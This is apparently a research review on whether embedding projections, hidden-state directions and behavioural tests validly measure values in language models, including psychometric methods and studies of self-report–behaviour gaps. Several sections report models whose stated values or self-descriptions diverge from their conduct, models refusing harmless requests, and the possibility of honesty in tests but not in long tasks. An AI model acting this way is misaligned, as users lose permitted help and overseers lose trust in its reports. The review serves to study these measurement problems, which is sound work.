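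A second possibility is that the phrases picked out the wrong direction. An embedding mostly represents what a text is about. The phrase "ethical" shares a topic, in a way, with a sentence about donating a kidney. But the phrase "ungrammatical" is about grammar, and "I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life" is not, even though it contains a grammatical error. The phrase's embedding would be close to that of a teacher's complaint about bad English, even if the complaint were grammatical. When no text in the set is about grammar, the remaining contrast could well be between praise and criticism, which also separates sentences about rescuers from sentences about thieves.

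The published figures fit this account. In OpenAI's space, the moral and grammatical directions themselves correlated at 0.58. If the sentences' vectors varied equally in every direction, that overlap alone would make the two sets of projections correlate at 0.58, so much of the 0.80 could come from the phrases used to build the directions. The control direction, for physical movement, correlated at only 0.04 with each of the two. This rules out an overlap among all directions built from phrases, but not a general direction of approval, because physical movement is neither good nor bad. A scale such as delicious to disgusting would be a better control.

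One can also ask how much grammar the grammatical projections contain once their overlap with the moral projections is gone. The partial correlation answers this:

r = (r_GH − r_GM × r_MH) / √[(1 − r_GM²)(1 − r_MH²)]

G stands for the grammatical projections, M for the moral projections and H for the human grammar ratings. With the published values of 0.14, 0.80 and −0.01, the result is about 0.25. Reducing the moral influence in Qwen2.5 7B made its price judgements much better, but the same kind of correction in the embedding space improves the measure of grammar only slightly. This suggests that the grammatical direction captured little about grammar even apart from the influence of morality.

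The embedding directions came from phrases and the hidden-state directions for morality and grammar came from full sentences, which may explain any difference between their results. A similar choice, between descriptions of values and example responses, greatly changed Liu and colleagues' embedding results. Researchers could easily test the effect of phrases by rebuilding the embedding directions from the sentences that Cho and colleagues used for the open models and scoring the 68 sentences again. If the grammatical projections then followed grammar, the phrases would explain why they didn't before.

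The third explanation is the embedding model's age. OpenAI released text-embedding-3-large alongside updated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, more than two years before the GPT-5.4 models in the study. GPT-3.5's grammar ratings correlated at 0.56 with human moral ratings, not far from the embedding model's 0.68. The embedding might therefore be a reasonable guide to the OpenAI models of its own time and a poor one to GPT-5.4. But GPT-3.5's ratings also captured grammar much better than the embedding's projections did (0.70 against 0.14), and its price ratings tracked morality. The two models are close on two of the four correlations in the table and far apart on the other two.

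These explanations are compatible, and each may contribute to the grammatical result. The phrases seem to contribute most, because they explain both the failure to follow grammar and the success in following morality, and they apply equally to OpenAI's model and Google's.

Researchers could test the echo directly in GPT-OSS, because OpenAI has published its weights. GPT-OSS rated both scales well, as GPT-5.4 does. If morality still influenced the grammar projections of its hidden states, that would be evidence for an echo in OpenAI's models that doesn't depend on an embedding. The study doesn't report projections for GPT-OSS.

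### Seventeen actions are a small sample

The four versions of an action are not independent. A kidney donation, for example, has nearly the same moral rating in all four, so the 68 sentences in each set provide only 17 separate moral cases. The study's analyses of variance treat the sentences as independent, which can make an effect of morality look more certain than it is.

The published figures allow a worst-case correction. The analyses estimate random variation with 56 degrees of freedom, but only 14 of these come from differences between actions at the same moral level. In the worst case, if all the random variation lies in those differences, the correct F is the published F divided by 4 (56/14).

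| Effect of morality on | Published F | Worst-case F | Worst-case p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings | 26.0 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings | 22.8 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B's grammar projections | 12.2 | 3.1 | 0.08 |

The two effects on behaviour remain under the worst-case correction. The evidence for an echo in Qwen3 14B becomes marginal, although the true correction is probably smaller. The evidence is stronger in Qwen3 8B, where morality strongly affected the grammar projections (F = 40.9, or 10.2 in the worst case) but only slightly affected the grammar ratings.

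The hidden-state results also need checking because of problems in the paper's appendix. Its layer-by-layer tables for economic projections repeat the figures for grammatical projections in Gemma-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, so readers can't use them to check how the economic projections change across layers, including the reversal to −0.80. Other tables contradict each other. For Gemma-2 at layer 20, one gives an F of 46.1 for the effect of grammatical errors on the grammar projections, and another gives 0.68, so it's unclear whether the direction measures grammar well at that layer or not at all.

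## What agreement and disagreement between measures can prove

Suppose researchers avoided these problems and scored the same sentences in three ways for one open model, using an embedding model, the open model's hidden states and the open model's own ratings. The correlations between these scores would not by themselves show whether any two measures are directly linked, because measures can agree without a direct link or disagree despite one.

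### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that a test score depends partly on the attribute being measured and partly on the procedure used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher needs to measure at least two attributes with at least two procedures. The correlations among all the resulting scores form a multitrait–multimethod matrix, and the paper explains how to read it.

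The matrix below covers moral and grammatical goodness. Its figures are made up, and show roughly what three good methods would produce on sentences in which the two kinds of goodness are unrelated.

| | Embedding, moral | Embedding, grammar | Hidden state, moral | Hidden state, grammar | Behaviour, moral | Behaviour, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, moral | (0.90) | | | | | |
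| Embedding, grammar | 0.20 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Hidden state, moral | **0.70** | 0.10 | (0.90) | | | |
| Hidden state, grammar | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.85) | | |
| Behaviour, moral | **0.60** | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Behaviour, grammar | 0.05 | **0.55** | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.15 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with a repeat of itself, such as a direction built from a second set of examples. The bold figures compare the same value across methods and must be high for convergent validity. The plain figures compare moral with grammatical goodness, so they must be low. They can be a little higher where both scores come from the same method, because its quirks affect both.

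A bold figure should also be higher than any plain figure that involves either of its two measures. If human ratings are used in place of behaviour, OpenAI's embedding model fails this test on grammar, because its grammar projections followed morality in Cho and colleagues' study. Its moral projections pass narrowly, with a bold figure of 0.82 against a plain figure of 0.80.

With three or more values, Campbell and Fiske also require the pattern of relations among the values to be the same whichever method measures them. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for this. The researcher lists the correlations between the values within each method, then correlates the two lists. Pellert and colleagues' 0.74 for the circle of human values is the same kind of figure. It meets the requirement about pattern but provides none of the bold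 figures, which need both methods to score the same cases. Pellert and colleagues' cases were people for one method and the coordinates of a vector for the other, which cannot be paired.

The methods should also be as different as possible. If two methods are very similar, their agreement shows reliability more than validity. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, applies the matrix with two personality questionnaires as the methods. The model answers both, so any habit in how it answers questionnaires can raise the correlation between them. Embedding and hidden-state scores have a milder form of this problem. Both are projections onto a direction, and if researchers build the two directions from the same sentences, any accidental difference between the good and bad examples can affect both scores.

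A matrix can show that a measure is distinct from the other attributes in the matrix, but not from attributes left out of it. Campbell and Fiske remark that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but that a researcher should also distinguish it from leadership. Similarly, moral goodness is fairly easy to distinguish from grammar but harder to distinguish from pleasantness and general approval, so a moral direction that passed against grammar could still fail against the other two.

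Psychologists usually compute these correlations across people. Researchers who study language models can compute them across sentences within one model or across models. A correlation across sentences shows whether two measures rank deeds in the same order. It can be very high for every model, since nearly all of them rank rescues above thefts, so researchers need a correlation across models to find out which of two models is more honest.

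### Agreement through a common cause

An embedding score and a chatbot's ratings can agree simply because both resemble human judgement. The partial correlation, which separated grammar from morality in the embedding projections, can estimate how much agreement remains when human ratings are held constant.

If an embedding score correlates at 0.82 with human moral ratings and a chatbot's ratings correlate with them at 0.99, as in Cho and colleagues' study, then the embedding score and the chatbot's ratings must correlate between about 0.73 and 0.89. Even a correlation of 0.82 between them would not be strong support for the proxy, because their resemblance to human ratings would by itself produce a correlation of 0.82 × 0.99, or about 0.81. The partial correlation after controlling for human ratings would be only about 0.10, so the embedding score would account for about 1% of the variation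 in the chatbot's ratings that human ratings leave unexplained.

At a correlation of 0.99, human ratings account for 98% of the variance in the chatbot's ratings, and some of the remaining 2% is chance. Even an excellent proxy would have almost nothing left to predict on these sentences once human ratings are accounted for, so the low partial correlation doesn't show whether the proxy is good or bad.

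Partial correlations can also be too high, because controlling for noisy human ratings removes only part of the influence of human judgement. Suppose an embedding score correlates at 0.80 with people's true evaluations, a model's ratings correlate with them at 0.90, and nothing else links the two measures. The two measures will correlate at 0.72. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.90, the partial correlation will be 0.21, although it should be zero.

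A better test needs sentences about deeds that the model judges differently from people. A researcher could ask the model about thousands of deeds, keep those on which it differs most from people, and measure the differences again with new answers, since some of the largest will be flukes. If the embedding differs from people on the same deeds, human judgement can't explain the agreement between the embedding and the model's answers. Something that most networks have in common still might explain it, so the researcher should check whether an embedding model from another company also differs from people on those deeds.

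Researchers could instead train copies of an open model to hold different values, such as one that excuses lying and one that condemns it, and check whether a measure ranks the copies correctly. This method can test a hidden-state measure but not a proxy embedding, which gives every copy the same scores.

Language models may also share tendencies that people lack. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models describe themselves on 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests. Five traits emerged from the answers. He then had 151 people and a panel of three language models rate what the models wrote in response to ordinary requests. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the self-descriptions correlated at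 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. This was despite a correlation of 0.59 between the two sets of ratings.

If a single common factor produced all three scores, the correlation of 0.18 should have been at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. With only 25 models, the shortfall could be chance, and Contreras calls it suggestive. But it is a reason for caution, because researchers often use a language model to score the behaviour they use as their criterion. A measure taken from a language model may then agree with the criterion because of something language models have in common.

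### Disagreement through noise

Random error lowers correlations. The standard formula for this attenuation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A true correlation of 0.80 between measures with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 will appear as 0.80 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Squaring the correlation gives the variance the measures share, which would appear to be 27% when it is actually 64%.

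*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists three kinds of stability that a measure of a language model needs: across repeated runs, across prompts with the same meaning, and across items meant to measure the same thing. An embedding score has the first automatically, because a fixed network gives the same text essentially the same vector every time. The resulting reliability near 1 can make the score seem more reliable than it is. Researchers have to test the other two kinds by paraphrasing the sentences and rebuilding the direction from new examples.

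Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. Contreras used this correction to check whether noise explained the mismatch between self-descriptions and human ratings of behaviour. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the correlation was −0.14 before correction and −0.18 after it, so noise did not explain the lack of a positive relationship. For verbosity, which covers disclaimers and unrequested extras, the correction raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71.

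The corrected correlation of 0.71 is less impressive than it looks, because the correction also widens the uncertainty. The interval around 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Multiplying both ends by the same factor gives about −0.32 to 1.24, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. Marsh and colleagues recommend estimating measurement error from the start, by measuring each trait with several indicators and comparing what they have in common. For a moral direction, the indicators could be five or six directions built from separate sets of examples.

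### Other reasons for disagreement

Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither method measures the attribute adequately, only one does, or the attribute is not a single thing, so each method measures a different tendency.

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Noise | Agreement rises as researchers average over more paraphrases, example sets and repeated answers |
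| Wrong proxy | In an open model, hidden states predict behaviour and the embedding does not, with both directions built from the same examples |
| Wrong direction | A direction built from different examples in the same embedding space does predict behaviour |
| Poor behavioural test | The embedding predicts other tests of the same value, and those tests agree with each other but not with this one |
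| Value represented but not acted on | Hidden states predict the model's judgements but not its choices, and changing them along the direction changes only the judgements |
| Post-training that changed outputs more than representations | Hidden states and behaviour agree in the base version, and post-training then shifts the behaviour but hardly moves the hidden states |

It is hard to tell whether the embedding is the wrong proxy or the direction is wrong, because a researcher can't try every set of examples that could define a direction. One shortcut is to train a regression to predict the model's ratings from all the numbers in the embedding, then test it on new sentences. If the regression can't predict where the model's ratings differ from people's, a better choice of examples is unlikely to help. If it can, the embedding contains the information but the direction doesn't capture it.

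Outsiders studying a closed model such as GPT-5.4 can check whether a disagreement comes from noise, a wrong direction or a poor behavioural test, because these checks need only the model's answers and an embedding model. Checking the other three explanations requires the model's hidden states, and checking whether post-training is the cause also requires the base version. Someone who finds that OpenAI's embeddings disagree with GPT-5.4's behaviour can therefore rule out at most three of the six explanations.

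Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, show how researchers might separate a failure to know from a failure to act. They had the open model GPT-OSS 20B find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to read its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its hidden states, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. They could then divide the value lost through a bad move into two parts:

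total loss = loss from not choosing the best move given its beliefs + loss from uncertainty about the situation

In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, the average loss before the model reasoned was 0.676, of which 0.514 came from moves that didn't fit its beliefs. After reasoning, the loss from these moves fell to 0.288, although the beliefs the probes recovered had become less certain. In three examples, the model also walked into walls after correctly reporting that the way was blocked.

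Some of this gap may come from the method. The inferred values predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If the researchers misjudged what the model valued, some sensible moves would count as failures to act on its beliefs. The maze also involves no moral values, but the same distinction would be useful for them. A model that pads an invoice may not recognise the fraud, or may recognise it and go ahead anyway, and the two problems need different remedies.

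Post-training is the most popular explanation for such gaps, but also the least tested. Contreras suggests that it teaches models to describe themselves as helpful and careful without making them behave that way, but he doesn't compare models before and after post-training. Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities that each version assigns to the possible answers.

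### How stable is the behavioural criterion?

A poor behavioural test can make a good embedding measure look bad. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better test from realistic requests. They took 104 queries from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts. The 681 participants also filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, so the researchers could check whether, for instance, people who valued benevolence tended to identify with a particular response.

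This is stricter than having annotators label the values a text seems to express. When Han, Choi and colleagues checked samples from two existing datasets in the same way, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labels.

From 5,200 correlations between 520 responses and ten values, they kept the 549 that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters each, about 220 would pass by chance even if no response were related to any value, so up to two-fifths of the 549 could be due to chance. They also cite these correlations as evidence of validity, although they used the same correlations to select the items. Testing the selected items on new participants would be fairer.

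For the 44 language models the researchers tested, the items for each value were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 and 0.96. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. But a consistent measure can still fail to predict behaviour, as Contreras's questionnaire did despite alphas of at least 0.93. Discriminant validity is also doubtful. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence, but the result could also mean that the items don't separate the two values.

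Value Portrait asks a model how similar a given response is to its "own thoughts", so despite its realism it is another self-report and doesn't measure what the model writes. The links between its items and values also come from people, and a response that appeals to benevolent people may appeal to a model for a different reason.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest study of how context affects value scores. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 contexts, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy over five levels each. They then converted the answers into scores on ten of Schwartz's values. They report a total of about 31.8 million queries, though 150,000 queries for each of 106 models comes to 15.9 million.

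Scores for universalism and benevolence hardly changed between contexts, while those for power, stimulation and hedonism changed a lot. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy affected six. Reasoning before answering made models about 12% less sensitive to context overall, but 13% more sensitive to prompts about risk. A behavioural score for power from a single context is therefore a weak criterion, and an embedding score that disagrees with it may not be wrong.

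The instability may partly reflect how the study measures those values. In its results for two small models, every change in stimulation is a multiple of 0.125 and every change in power is close to a multiple of one-sixth. This suggests that each score is based on very few questions, so one changed answer moves it a lot. The stability of benevolence is also ambiguous, because models that always give the most benevolent answer all get the same stable score, which can't distinguish between them.

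Zhang, Chen and colleagues also describe answers as unstable across repeated runs. When two models predicted which emoji goes with a tweet, more than half of the queries got inconsistent answers in five attempts. This doesn't measure how much the models' answers about values vary.

The two studies disagree about which values models favour. Value Portrait puts achievement near the bottom for most models, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues list it among the three dominant values of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' rankings may be unreliable, because their paper's text and table give different dominant values for the largest group of human respondents. Still, if two behavioural measures disagree this much, an embedding score can't match both.

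### Stated values and actions

Questionnaires are the easiest behavioural measure to run, and several recent studies compare models' answers with what the models do. In Contreras's study, the average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings of behaviour was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, and people rated it much more so.

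The human ratings weren't the problem, because simple counts gave similar results. Models that described themselves as verbose wrote hardly more words than the others (a correlation of 0.12). But the form of the question had a large method effect within the questionnaire itself. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

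*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted the behaviour of 25 models poorly, even though it matched the situations to the questions more closely by deriving its scenarios from the questionnaire statements. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that stable personality profiles didn't consistently predict behaviour in tasks.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values corresponded only modestly to choices in scenarios, for people as well as models. Some of this gap may therefore come from the questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines this by comparing specific questions with broad personality scales, and questions asked in the same session as the task with questions asked separately. It describes the match between self-report and behaviour as selective,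 so a questionnaire may be useful only under some conditions.

Asking models to reason aloud doesn't close the gap between their stated values and their behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found that they still diverged when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured social bias separately in the written reasoning and the answers of five open models, and in most cases the two correlated below 0.6. Noise could explain part of these low correlations, because the study measured bias in the reasoning with automatic methods and used another language model's verdicts as the standard.

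These findings suggest that an embedding score can match a model's questionnaire answers without predicting its conduct. If the score correlates at 0.80 with the answers, and the answers correlate at 0.09 with conduct, the score's correlation with conduct could be anywhere between about −0.53 and 0.67. Researchers therefore have to measure conduct directly to find out whether the score predicts it.

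### Which measure should yield

Suppose a model's hidden states suggest indifference to honesty, but the model behaves honestly in every test. The case for trusting the behaviour is that a system affects people through what it does. A customer who gets an honest answer about a loan has no reason to care how the answer's representation projects onto some direction. The projection also depends on choices of examples, layer and formula, any of which could be wrong. On this view, researchers should trust a measure of representations only if it predicts behaviour, and discard it if it doesn't.

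The argument against using tests of behaviour as the standard is that a test covers only a small part of a model's behaviour. Scores for some values shift when the prompt mentions hierarchy or risk, and two versions of the same questionnaire can produce unrelated rankings of models. A model that is honest in a hundred short scenarios may not be honest during a long task with a deadline. If it isn't, a measure based on its hidden states may have been correct where the test was wrong. None of the self-report studies described here checks whether behaviour in its tests matches behaviour in everyday use.

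Both sides appeal to behaviour that nobody has measured yet, so researchers could settle particular cases by measuring it. They would need a hidden-state score, an ordinary behavioural test and a new kind of conduct, such as long tasks with real tools, all recorded for a large set of models. Suppose the behavioural test correlates at 0.50 with the new conduct and so accounts for 25% of its variance. Suppose also that the hidden-state score correlates at 0.40 with the new conduct and at 0.30 with the test. Together, the two measures account for

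(0.50² + 0.40² − 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.32

or 32% of the variance. The hidden-state score would then have provided information that the test missed, even though it was the weaker predictor of the two. If it correlated at 0.80 with the test instead, the total would be exactly 25%, and reading the hidden states would have added nothing to the prediction.
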